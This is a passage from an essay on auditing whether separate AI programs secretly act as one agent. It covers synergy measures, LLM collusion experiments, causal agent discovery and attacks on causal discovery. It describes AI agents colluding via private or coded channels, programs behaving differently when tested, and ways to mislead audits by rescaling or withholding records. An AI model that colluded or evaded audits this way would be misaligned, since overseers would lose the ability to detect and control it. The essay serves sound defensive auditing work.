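Most cases are less clear, because there are three equations and four unknowns. When an order needs both reviewers' approval, the equations allow any synergy from 0.19 to 0.50 bits. Choosing a single value requires a rule for measuring redundancy. Williams and Beer's rule takes each outcome, finds the smaller amount of information that either source gives about it, and averages these amounts over the outcomes. For the two reviewers, it gives 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, work through the same example and get 0.31 bits with a rule from data privacy,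 which measures how much one could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either source alone.

Nobody has settled which rule for measuring redundancy is right. Pérez-Reche (2026) notes in a review of the field, *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, that some of the properties people want from a redundancy measure contradict each other. An auditor who reports an amount of synergy should therefore name the rule used and show the result under at least one other rule.

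The number of parts in the decomposition also grows very quickly with the number of sources. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579, and six give 7,828,352. Riedl and Rosas regard the full calculation as intractable for six or more sources, so anyone studying a system that large has to use a shortcut.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried three shortcuts on groups of language models playing a guessing game. Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see each other's guesses, and they don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

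The game is hard for agents that think alike. Ten identical guesses add up to a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 163. If all ten agents lower their guesses after "too high" and raise them after "too low", the total swings back and forth around the target. The group can succeed only if some agents behave differently from others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the game's instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also received a fictional identity with a job and a personality. In the third condition, the agents received identities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

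The first of the three measures is pairwise synergy. Let Xᵢ be agent i's guess, recorded as above or below the middle of its range of deviations from an equal share of the target, with a prime again marking the next round. The calculation divides what two agents' present guesses reveal about their joint future,

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ ; Xᵢ′, Xⱼ′) = Red + Unqᵢ + Unqⱼ + Syn,

and keeps the synergy. The group's score is the median over all 45 pairs. That is a poor choice for an auditor looking for a coalition within a larger system, because seven linked agents account for only 21 of the 45 pairs. The median could stay at zero even if those seven acted as one, so an auditor should also look at the individual pairs.

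The whole-system criterion compares the group with the sum of its members. If V is the group's error, the difference between its total guess and the target, the score is

S = I(V ; V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ ; V′).

A positive score means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' separate predictions added together. Riedl and Rosas warn that a negative score is inconclusive, because the formula can subtract the same shared information once for every member. Suppose five programs follow a single plan, all buying one day and all waiting the next, and V is the group's choice. The group's present choice gives 1 bit about its next one, but so does each program's choice. The score is therefore 1 − 5 = −4 bits, even though all five programs follow the same plan.

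The triplet gain asks whether three agents together predict the group's next error better than the best pair among them:

G₃ = I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xₖ ; V′) − max [ I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ ; V′), I(Xᵢ, Xₖ ; V′), I(Xⱼ, Xₖ ; V′) ].

If three random bits determine the next outcome by the odd-or-even rule, the gain is 1 bit, but if four bits determine it, the gain is zero for every triplet.

To estimate what scores chance alone would produce, Riedl recalculated the measures on shuffled records, 200 times in the main analyses. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which removes any lasting roles. Another reordered short blocks of rounds, which keeps each guess with the agent that made it but breaks up the sequence. A group's p-value is roughly the share of shuffled records that score at least as high as the real one, so a low value means that chance alone would rarely produce so high a score.

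About 32% of the groups had p-values below 0.05 for pairwise synergy. The share was 37% in the plain condition, 44% with personas, and 18% when the agents had personas and also had to think about the others. Only about 3.5% of the groups had p-values below 0.05 on the whole-system criterion. The triplet gain was close to zero in both conditions with personas. It was slightly positive in the plain condition, which Riedl attributes to temporary correlations and oscillation.

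### One system is not six hundred

The 3.5% figure is surprisingly low. If no group had any synergy, a well-calibrated test would still give 5% of them p-values below 0.05, or about 30 of the 600, but the whole-system criterion flagged about 21. Yet when Riedl pooled the p-values of all the groups, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both results can be true because many slightly low p-values can add up to overwhelming evidence against chance, even when hardly any single group looks unusual. Riedl pooled the groups with Fisher's method, which sums −2 ln p over all of them. If only chance is at work, the geometric mean of the p-values is about 0.37. With 600 groups, a geometric mean of 0.25 is enough to bring the pooled p-value down to 10⁻¹⁶.

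The tilt is harder to explain. It could reflect weak synergy in most groups or some other difference between real and shuffled records, since shuffling also removes ordinary trends over time. Riedl corrected for trends by subtracting straight-line trends and, separately, by comparing the groups with simulated agents that mechanically halve the remaining range. The typical score on the whole-system criterion stayed above zero under both corrections.

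Pairwise synergy was less stable. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, synergy remained significant after the straight-line correction in the plain and persona conditions but not in the third. Under the comparison with simulated agents, it was significant only in the third condition. Results also varied between models. The pooled p-value on the whole-system criterion was 0.0002 for groups of Qwen3 agents, 0.66 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 1 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

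An auditor usually has to judge a single system. Suppose one system in ten is linked in the way Riedl's groups may have been, and the tests catch linked systems at the rates he found and falsely flag 5% of the others. An alarm on pairwise synergy would then raise the chance that the system is linked from 10% to about 42%, which justifies a closer look but not a verdict. The test would also miss two in three linked systems. An alarm on the whole-system criterion would not help, because linked systems would trigger it less often than unlinked ones.

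The auditor can improve on this by collecting more data from the same system. With a test copy, they could restart the five purchasing programs several hundred times with fresh orders and pool the results. Longer records also help. Riedl's games ended when a group hit the target, nearly a quarter of them before the tenth round, but purchasing programs may leave years of logs.

### The cost of testing every group

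More data does not help if the tie involves more components than the test compares. Riedl says that working with pairs is "bound to miss synergy of a higher order", and the triplet gain extends the search by only one component. To rule out hidden ties of every size, an auditor would have to test every group of two or more:

| Components | Pairs | Triplets | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
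| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

Testing every group of two or more components is easy for the five purchasing programs. Ten components form 1,013 such groups, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per test would produce about ten false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, the auditor could require a p-value below 0.05 / 1,013, or about 0.00005. A shuffling test with 200 shuffles cannot produce a p-value that low. The test would need at least 20,000 shuffles for each group, or about 20 million in all. With twenty components, the total rises to about 22 trillion.

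One way to save work is to start with the whole system. Total correlation,

TC = Σₖ H(Xₖ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ),

compares the components' separate uncertainties, H, with their joint uncertainty. It is zero only if all the variables are independent, so a tie of any order raises it. In the XOR example, the two bits and the order have 3 bits of separate uncertainty but only 2 bits of joint uncertainty, so the total correlation is 1 bit. The auditor can then leave out one component at a time and see whether the total falls. For ten components and a recorded outcome, that takes eleven calculations instead of 1,013. It doesn't reduce the amount of data needed, though, which grows with the number of possible combinations, as it does in a leakage test.

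Another common shortcut, O-information, gives the balance between redundancy and synergy as a single number. Pérez-Reche calculates that three copies of one bit score +1 and three bits tied by XOR score −1. A system that contains both groups, with no connection between them, therefore scores 0, the same as six unrelated programs, so an auditor can't conclude from a score of 0 that the components are independent.

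Testing a specific suspicion takes far fewer records than testing a general one. Ten bits could follow 1,023 odd-or-even rules. A wrong rule has one chance in two of matching the outcome on any given day, so after twenty days the chance that even one wrong rule has matched every time is about one in a thousand. Three weeks of records would be enough to find the right rule, if the programs follow it without error and the auditor thinks to test for it.

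### Synergy without a common agent

Finding synergy does not prove that the components are one agent. Suppose two departments each have a buying program, and the two programs are unconnected. The accounting software blocks payment if both programs order the same part on the same day, in case the order is a duplicate. A payment therefore goes out only if exactly one program orders. If each program independently orders on half of all days, knowing one program's choice does not help predict whether a payment goes out, but knowing both choices determines it. The synergy is a full bit, as it was for the negotiator and the orderer, but here it comes from a rule in the accounting software.

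Hidden common causes can produce synergy too. Pérez-Reche describes systems whose parts never interact directly but respond to the same changing environment. Ties among three or more parts appear when an observer leaves that environment out. But he also cites a proof that a shared environment creates only redundancy if its fluctuations follow a bell curve and its influence on the parts is constant. Synergy requires that the influence vary over time or that the parts also interact directly. A steady price feed is therefore a less likely explanation for synergy than for simple agreement, but an auditor cannot dismiss it for that reason alone.

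Riedl's experiment shows how synergy can mislead an auditor. His agents could not exchange messages and were connected only by feedback that depended on everyone's guesses, yet about a third of the groups showed significant pairwise synergy. This synergy was least common among agents told to think about the others, although their guesses were the most closely aligned with the group's next error. An auditor who ranked the groups by synergy would therefore have put the best-aligned ones last.

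Riedl and Rosas explain that components must differ from each other to produce synergy, and that perfectly synchronised copies can produce only redundancy. A low synergy score is therefore no evidence against the system being one agent.

### Judging a group by its results

Joint control is easier to detect from its results. If a group of programs decides whether an order goes out, their combined choices must carry information about that order, even if each program's choices carry little or no information alone. The XOR rule hides the decision from an auditor who reads one program's memory, but four hundred overpriced pumps still arrive at the warehouse. The auditor can therefore check first whether the programs' results fit the objective the company gave them, and investigate later how the programs are connected.

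Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built a framework for this kind of test. They give teams of language models tasks with a known scoring rule, such as scheduling hospital patients, dividing up software work or arranging meetings. Let F be the score that the whole team should maximise, x* the best joint choice, x_S the choices of a suspected coalition S, and x̄ a baseline set of choices for everyone else. The coalition counts as collusive to degree Δ if

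F(x*) − F(x_S, x̄) ≥ Δ.

The left side is the regret, which is how much the team loses because of what the coalition chose. Perfect play is rarely a realistic standard, so in practice the researchers take x* to be what the same team does in normal operation. This baseline matters because a team can also score badly through incompetence.

A second measure shows who bears the loss. Each agent i receives a share rᵢ of the team's score, and its own regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice:

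δᵢ = max rᵢ(xᵢ, others' choices) − rᵢ(actual choices).

The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of those inside. If two suspected programs have regrets of 1 and 3, and the other three have 4, 5 and 6, the averages are 2 and 5, so the advantage is 3.

The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The coalition's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but 19 coin tosses come up heads at least 11 times about one time in three. Matched runs showed an average gain of 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the effect could well be zero. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Nineteen coin tosses come up heads at least 15 times only about one time in a hundred.

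Another language model read the agents' messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The private channel raised this score by 0.51 on average (interval 0.35 to 0.71), even when nobody had asked the agents to collude. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a private channel reliably leads to talk that looks collusive, but not reliably to collusive actions. An auditor who read only the messages would therefore accuse some agents that had gained nothing by them. The auditor could also miss agents that did collude, especially if their messages were in code.

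Small samples were a problem here, as in Riedl's study. Each model played only ten versions of the task in each condition. The researchers then ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on fifty versions and found an average gain of 2.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this finding exploratory because they picked that model after its first results looked suspicious.

Experiments in the hospital task show why an auditor needs both measures. The researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the team's score. Those that included the agent in charge of supplies usually succeeded. The team's regret was no higher than an honest team's, and the coalition usually gained, so an auditor who checked only the team's score would have missed them. Other coalitions were told to damage the team even at their own expense. When these included the supplies agent, they raised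 the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.09 for the first group. An auditor who looked only for agents that had profited could have missed these coalitions.

A test of results can also help show how a coalition works. In another experiment, a monitor read the private channel and posted any collusive planning where the whole team could see it. The coalition's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, so much of the coordination evidently went through the private channel.

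The researchers in these experiments knew in advance which agents to suspect, so they skipped the hardest part of an agency audit, which is identifying the group. An auditor without that knowledge would have to consider 1,013 possible groups of two or more among ten components. The calculation is easy because each agent's regret has to be computed only once, but some group will always look better off than the rest by chance. The auditor should therefore use one set of runs to pick a suspected group and a fresh set to test it.

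The company must also know what a good result would have been. This is clear enough when it pays double the going rate for pumps, but many business decisions have no agreed score. And a group that acts as one can produce perfect results for years if the orders that serve its goal happen to serve the company's too. There is no regret to measure until the two goals conflict, so an auditor who does not want to wait must create a conflict on purpose.

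## Experiments that show which decisions serve one goal

An auditor can make two goals conflict by changing what the programs' choices lead to. Suppose the auditor suspects that the purchasing programs are working for the firm that makes the overpriced pumps. In a test copy of the system, the auditor redirects the payments for the pumps to another firm, while the company still pays the same price and gets the same pumps. Programs that serve the pump maker now have a reason to choose differently, because buying its pumps no longer earns it anything, while programs that serve the company have no such reason.

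*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a formal method. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (the rule by which they choose actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

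### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses whether to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

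0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right.

A mouse that always goes right out of habit behaves exactly the same way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can change q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it notices, which brings its chance of finding the cheese back to 70%. The mouse with the habit will keep going right and find the cheese only 30% of the time. The experimenter can also change the ice. If p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slips to the side it did not choose, so a mouse that wants the cheese on the right has to aim left.

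Kenton and colleagues represent the example with three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice D, its position X, and its reward U, which is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Each also has a mechanism variable, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism variable is p for the position, q for the reward, and the mouse's policy for the choice.

Carrying the mouse to the left square once changes its position but not the mechanism. The mouse has already chosen by then, so its choice cannot reflect the change. To change a mechanism, an experimenter must change p or q for many trials in a row, so that the mouse has time to learn.

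### Telling goals from means

The method finds causal arrows by a procedure called leave-one-out. To check whether a variable W directly affects a variable V, the experimenter fixes all the other variables, changes W, and watches V. There is an arrow from W to V if, for some setting y of the other variables Y and some pair of values w and w′,

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′)).

This procedure can find joint control that observation misses. In the earlier example, an order for pumps goes out only if the negotiator's bit and the orderer's bit differ. If the auditor holds the orderer's bit at 0 and changes the negotiator's bit from 0 to 1, the order goes out. The procedure also works with more bits when the outcome depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, because changing any one bit while holding the others fixed always changes the outcome.

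The auditor may need to try many settings, though. If an order goes out whenever at least one of two programs requests it, stopping one program has an effect only when the other isn't requesting the order. For ten yes-or-no variables, setting nine in every possible way and observing the tenth takes 512 experiments, or 5,120 for all ten, not counting the mechanism variables. Kenton and colleagues note that faster procedures exist but usually need stronger assumptions.

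The arrows also have to distinguish what an agent wants from what it uses to get it. The mouse's policy responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese. To test which one it values for its own sake, the experimenter makes the reward independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the ice mattered only as a means. The reward has no further effects to cut off in this example, so the mouse still adapts when the cheese moves, which shows that it values the cheese for its own sake.

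Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the reward's mechanism to the mouse's policy a terminal edge. For an edge to be terminal, the policy must keep responding to the variable's mechanism after the experimenter removes the variable's downstream effects, and it must stop responding if the agent's choice no longer affects anything. The mouse, for example, has no reason to respond to where the cheese is if its choice doesn't affect where it ends up.

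The method then identifies agents using terminal edges, which run from the mechanisms of goals to the mechanisms of decisions. All decisions and goals connected by terminal edges belong to one agent. In another of the paper's examples, a system makes two decisions in a row, and a human can override either of them. The policies for both decisions respond to the same final payoff, so the method assigns both decisions to one agent.

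### Which programs the method groups together

For the purchasing programs, the decisions are the orderer's choice of supplier and the reviewer's approval, and a possible goal is the pump maker's income. Suppose that after the auditor redirects that income, the orderer starts buying from other firms and the reviewer starts rejecting overpriced pumps. The auditor also has to rule out that the income is only a means to something else, such as a rebate the pump maker pays the company. If both programs still respond to the income after the auditor removes the rebate, there are terminal edges from the income to both decisions. The method then assigns the orderer and the reviewer to one agent, even if they never exchange a message.

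A shared source of information does not create a terminal edge between two programs. If both read the same price feed but each pursues its own department's savings, the feed matters only because it affects those savings. Once the auditor cuts the feed off from everything it affects, neither program has a reason to respond to changes in it.

The method treats separate agents as one when they share a goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preferences it has to work out from the human's behaviour. Human and robot have the same payoff, so the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The researchers regard this as an error and hope to correct it. The method would also group five honest programs that all try to save the company money as one agent. The auditor should therefore report the goal along with the grouping,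 because a shared goal is a problem for the company only if it is the wrong goal. A second review can still be useful when the reviewers share a goal, since two honest reviewers can make different mistakes.

The result also depends on which variables the auditor records. If the auditor leaves out a decision, the method instead labels the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. This can help the auditor. If an unrecorded controller steers two programs toward the pump maker's income, both programs can still show a terminal edge from that income. If the auditor leaves out a goal, the method labels that goal's direct causes as goals. Suppose the pump maker earns money from pumps and seals, one program buys the pumps and another buys the seals, and the auditor records both kinds of sales but not the total income. The method will then report two goals and two agents.

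The method can also group opponents as one agent if the auditor leaves out the variables that represent their separate goals. Suppose a buying program seeks a low price and a selling program seeks a high one, and the auditor records only the price they agree on. Both policies respond to changes in how the price comes about, so both have a terminal edge from the price, and the method identifies them as one agent. It detects that the price matters to each program's goal, but not whether the program seeks a higher or lower one. To separate them, the auditor can add the buyer's savings and the seller's profit as variables and change them one at a time.

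The method cannot detect that one agent made several decisions if those decisions can be reasoned about independently. Its first assumption is that such decisions belong to separate agents because, as Kenton and colleagues concede, no experiment could show whether one agent or two had made them. Suppose one agent uses one program to skim money from pump orders and another to skim money from stationery orders, aiming to maximize the total. Neither scheme affects the other, so the method identifies two agents.

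An auditor may be able to get around this by making the decisions depend on each other. In a test copy, the two programs could share a budget with $1,000 left, which would earn $50 if spent on pumps and $200 if spent on stationery. A pump program that serves only its own earnings will spend the money, while one that serves the total will leave it for the stationery program. If the auditor lowers the stationery earnings to $20, the program that serves the total will spend the money on pumps instead. That response is a terminal edge from the stationery earnings to the pump program's policy, so it joins the two schemes. The same kind of test could distinguish the twins who care about each other's success from the twins who don't.

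The method can also overlook favours. In one of the paper's examples, two agents affect each other's payoffs, and one of them can affect its own payoff only by influencing the other's behaviour. The method labels that agent's decision and goal as ordinary variables, so it misses the agent. It could similarly miss a reviewer that approves bad orders so that the orderer will later favour the reviewer's vendor. To detect this, an auditor would have to let the orderer adapt to changes in the reviewer's policy instead of holding the orderer's policy fixed.

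Finally, the number of agents identified can depend on how detailed the model of the system is. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose an action. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction, so the method identifies two agents. If the model leaves out the critic's predictions, the method identifies one agent that seeks reward, which the researchers also consider an accurate description. They warn that someone who treats the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. An auditor who examines only individual programs could make the same mistake, and so should also test the programs as a group.

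### Programs that do not respond to the experiment

The proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that every agent responds as well as possible to every change the experimenter makes, but many real systems cannot. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when taken together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a cooling device. They say the same about most policies learned by trial and error that stay fixed after training.

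A purchasing program with a fixed policy might have learned in training to favour the pump maker. If the auditor redirects the pump maker's income, the program will keep buying the same pumps, so the auditor will find no edge from the income to the program's policy. An auditor with access to the training process could reveal the edge by training fresh copies, some with the income redirected and some without. A program that runs on a language model may not need retraining, because it may change its choices once it reads about new circumstances. But somebody has to tell it about them, and the result may depend on how it is told.

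A program can also behave differently in the test than in use. Suppose that in daily use the reviewer approves 90% of the pump maker's overpriced orders, but would approve only 20% if the pump maker earned nothing from them. In the test copy, it approves 20% whether or not the auditor has redirected the income. The auditor sees that redirecting the income has no effect, and so wrongly leaves the reviewer out of the group.

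The auditor can detect this from the part of the test in which nothing was changed. There the reviewer approved 20% of orders, compared with 90% of similar orders in the company's own records. A few dozen orders would be enough to show the difference. A program with a fixed policy would approve 90% throughout the test, matching the records but showing no response to the auditor's changes. In that case the auditor should try a change that any purchasing program ought to respond to, such as doubling the price. If the program ignores that as well, the test provides no evidence about its goals.

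These checks don't cover a program that responds normally to everything except the change that matters, so a response is better evidence than the lack of one. Small random changes in live purchasing, such as which of two equally good suppliers gets an order, are harder for a program to tell from ordinary business than a test copy is. But this method only works for changes that the company can accept and reverse.

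### Effects that cancel out

Live experiments can be expensive, so an auditor may try to learn the causal graph from records alone. Methods for this usually infer the graph's arrows from which variables depend on each other, with and without controlling for other variables. Most of them assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph's structure makes them so. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, summarises this assumption as "no causation without correlation". Its defenders usually argue that two effects could cancel out exactly only by an unlikely coincidence.

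Here is a case in which they do. Let X be how strongly the negotiator recommends a supplier, M how strictly the reviewer treats that supplier's orders, and Y the value of the orders that get through, all measured from their averages:

M = X + noise₁

Y = 0.6X − 0.6M + noise₂.

A strong recommendation raises the value of the orders directly, but it also makes the reviewer stricter, which lowers it by the same amount. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

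Y = −0.6 · noise₁ + noise₂.

X cancels out of the equation for Y. If X and the two noise terms are independent, X and Y have zero mutual information and are therefore uncorrelated. Randomising X doesn't help, because the reviewer still offsets every change. But if the auditor fixes M, each extra unit of X raises Y by 0.6. If X and both noise terms have equal variance, about 27 trials with M fixed give an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% significance level.

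A standard discovery method would miss the arrow from X to Y and reverse another. Because X and Y are independent, it draws no arrow between them. Each of them also depends on M, and if faithfulness holds, the only graph that fits this pattern has arrows from both X and Y into M. That would mean the orders influence the reviewer, when in fact the reviewer influences the orders. An auditor who knows which came first can rule out this graph, and one who suspects cancellation can compare X and Y among days with similar values of M, where their correlation is about 0.39.

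Even an approximate cancellation can make the correlation between X and Y hard to detect. If the reviewer's effect is −0.5 instead of −0.6, the correlation is about 0.09, and the auditor needs nearly a thousand records for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Kennaway argues that systems that keep something constant do so by cancelling outside influences, so cancellation in them is no coincidence. He simulated a simple controller whose output adds to a disturbance to give a quantity P, which the controller is designed to hold at zero. The output directly changes P, yet their correlation was 0.002. The disturbance and the output had a correlation of −0.999, although the disturbance reaches the controller only through P. Longer recordings and different settings don't change this pattern. Kennaway also shows that the link between a capacitor's voltage and current can disappear from every statistical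 measure, including mutual information, if the samples are too far apart. Similarly, a link between programs that would show up in hourly records could be undetectable in monthly ones.

If the purchasing programs together kept the pump maker's share of the company's spending at 30%, their orders would show almost no correlation with that share. Kennaway describes a test for this kind of control, in which the investigator disturbs a quantity that should move and, if it hardly moves, looks for whatever is counteracting the disturbance. The auditor could cancel some of the orderer's pump purchases and see whether another program makes up the pump maker's lost sales. The disturbance has to be small and slow enough for the programs to counteract.

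An ordinary stock-control program would also replace cancelled pumps, so the auditor must find out what the programs are keeping steady. If they buy replacement pumps from any supplier, they are protecting the stock. If they buy seals that aren't needed from the pump maker, they are protecting that company's income, and more than one program is probably doing so.

Control systems can also mislead experimenters. In Kennaway's example, a candle beside a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder because the thermostat turns down the heating. An auditor who tries to set a quantity that the programs control must either overpower them, and so observe them in an unusual state, or only add another disturbance.

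### Misleading records

Cancellation can arise without anyone intending to deceive, but someone who controls the records can also mislead a discovery method on purpose. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, did this by changing the scale of the variables. NOTEARS is a popular method that looks for the graph with the smallest squared prediction errors. For two variables A and B with correlation r, the errors of the two possible graphs differ by

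error(A → B) − error(B → A) = r² · [Var(A) − Var(B)].

The method therefore draws the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger variance. If A is a price in dollars with a variance of 4 and B is an order size with a variance of 9, the arrow runs from the price to the order size. Recording the price in cents multiplies its variance by 10,000 and reverses the arrow, although nothing about the purchases has changed.

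When Seng and colleagues had full control of the data, they obtained the graph they wanted in every attack they tried on simulated chains, forks and colliders (two causes with a common effect). When they controlled only some variables, success depended on the method's settings and on how strongly the variables depended on each other. Rescaling cannot create or remove dependence between variables, so it is a bigger threat to an auditor who wants to know which program controls which than to one who wants to know whether the programs are connected.

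*Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) proves that the best-scoring graphs don't depend on scale if the method uses log-likelihood (a measure of how probable a graph makes the data) instead of squared error. A search may still fail to find those graphs. For two variables with a straight-line relationship and bell-curve noise, both directions get the same log-likelihood score. This is correct because such data contain no evidence about direction, so an auditor who needs to know the direction has to use timing or an experiment.

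In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) tested eight causal discovery methods on simulated records to measure how much the scale of the variables affects the results. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are true, and is 1 for a perfect graph. DYNOTEARS, a relative of NOTEARS for records over time, scored 0.99, but 0.82 after they gave every variable the same variance. Rescaling didn't affect the three methods that ignore scale, but one of them, a classic test of whether one variable's past helps predict another, scored only about 0.43. An auditor can run a method on both the original and the rescaled records and distrust any arrow that changes.

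Leaving records out is harder to counter than changing their scale. Earlier attacks on causal discovery added false records, which digital signatures can prevent. In *Deception by Omission*, Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that an attacker can mislead causal discovery methods by withholding true records. In a simulation with three variables, they withheld 27% of the values, chosen to hide one causal link. All four learning methods missed that link in all 50 runs. When the researchers withheld the same amount at random, the methods always found it.

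Other tests gave less clear results. On real biological data with 11 variables, withholding about 14% of the values hid the chosen link from one method in 70% to 95% of runs, depending on the method's starting point. Withholding values at random hid it in 15% to 50% of runs. In a simulation with six variables, the attack removed 70% of the rows for two of them, but a method based on independence tests still found the link almost every time. Koyuncu and colleagues left open how to defend against such attacks.

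Signatures don't help when records are missing. For example, two programs might both buy on 45 of 100 days, both wait on 45, and differ on 10, with each program the only buyer on 5 of those. If 40 days of each kind of agreement go missing, the remaining 20 days show no dependence between the programs, even though every remaining record is genuine. The auditor can still notice that 80 days are missing if the records are numbered consecutively. Complete, signed and numbered logs are therefore a much better protection than signatures alone, though a company may not keep them unless the law requires it. If there is a gap, the auditor can ask suppliers or the bank for their copies. If the gap remains, the auditor should report that the records are not enough to settle the question.

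Guessing missing values is no substitute for having them. Six of the eight methods that Ferdous and Gani tested cannot handle missing values. The better of the other two scored 0.75 when values were missing at random and 0.62 when the highest values were missing. Ferdous and Gani tuned the methods' settings against the true graph, which an auditor doesn't have, so these scores are probably higher than an auditor would get.

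Instead of withholding records, someone could add false ones that look genuine, especially where data come from several firms. In *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, Kim (2026) calculates how far an attacker could shift an estimated effect by adding a given number of records, if each source can contribute only a limited number. In Kim's examples, even a few added records could matter. The method covers the estimate of a single effect, not a whole graph. An auditor could use it to calculate how many false records it would take to make the pump maker's influence disappear, and whether any one vendor could supply that many.

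### A causal graph from the operator

An auditor may accept a graph from the company or its vendors instead of learning it from records. Rovai (2026), in *Who Verifies the Graph?*, measured what happens if such a graph is wrong. He attacked his own earlier system, which checks each action that an AI agent proposes. It uses a supplied causal graph and past records to estimate whether the action would help, and approves it if the evidence is good enough. Rovai altered only the graph, not the data or the checking program.

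With the correct graph, the system approved no harmful actions among 1,050 simulated ones. Rovai then removed one link, which stood for a hidden common cause of the action and its outcome. At the benchmark's standard setting, 15.3% of all actions were then both harmful and approved. Leaving out the hidden cause did no damage when it was weak. In a separate simulation, he reversed one arrow, and the system approved harmful actions in 48.9% of cases and no beneficial ones. Each approval still came with a valid certificate, because the system's reasoning was correct for the graph it was given.

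The missing link resembles a controller that steers two programs but doesn't appear on the diagram, which is the omission an auditor counting agents should worry about most. The experiment studied harmful actions, not the number of agents, so its percentages don't apply to such an audit.

To repair this, Rovai tested each approved action on a sample of 500 randomised cases and compared the result with the estimate based on the graph. This caught every harmful approval caused by either error. With a correct graph, it raised 2 false alarms in 555 checks. When the hidden cause was too weak to change any decision, the check still flagged 547 of 554 approvals, and rejecting all of those actions made the system much less useful than having no check. Deciding again from the randomised data worked better. When the graph was missing a link, the system could do this and keep using the supplied graph.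 When an arrow was reversed, the system still approved harmful actions in 34.6% of cases if it reused the graph, but approved none if it ignored the graph. An auditor who finds an error in the company's diagram may not know which kind it is, and should start again from the experiment instead of correcting the diagram.

The graph with the missing link also led the system to reject nearly all beneficial actions, so checking only the approved actions did not reveal the whole problem. Those rejections had certificates too. Eliminating the harmful approvals took 127 experiments, and recovering the benefits that the correct graph would have allowed took another 614.

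In an agency audit, it is easy to neglect the pairs of programs that the graph shows as unconnected. In a firm with 200 programs, most of the 19,900 pairs will be in this group. If the auditor tests 300 of them at random and finds no connection, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of these pairs are connected. That could still be almost 200 pairs, so the auditor should also test the pairs that matter most, such as a buyer and its reviewer.

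The damage from a missing link depends on the graph's other links. *CAFÉ* (2025), a method for testing whether a machine-learning model has forgotten data it was supposed to forget, also relies on a supplied graph. Deleting the strongest link from that data caused no missed detections, because the influence could still take other routes. Adding a false link never caused a missed detection either, but it could make the test raise alarms in 80% to 93% of innocent cases. An auditor who isn't sure about a link should therefore include it, then confirm any alarm with an experiment before accusing anyone.

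A graph from someone who has no stake in the result also helps. The auditor can build one graph from the company's records, ask a second team to build another from the suppliers' records, and run the first experiments where the two disagree. *PRCD-MAP* (2026) combines a supplied graph with data by learning how far to trust the graph. With 20 variables and a graph deliberately corrupted so that only 20% of its entries were right, the method's AUROC was still at least 0.79. But it needs enough data to correct for a bad graph. In one set of tests with corrupted graphs, the AUROC was 0.64 with 50 time steps and 0.83 with 500.

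### The same behaviour from different wiring

Even a correct graph of a system's internal connections can be a poor guide to how many agents there are, because engineers can change the connections without changing what the system does. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this fact to argue that theories tying consciousness to particular patterns of connection in the brain, such as feedback loops, are either false or scientifically untestable.

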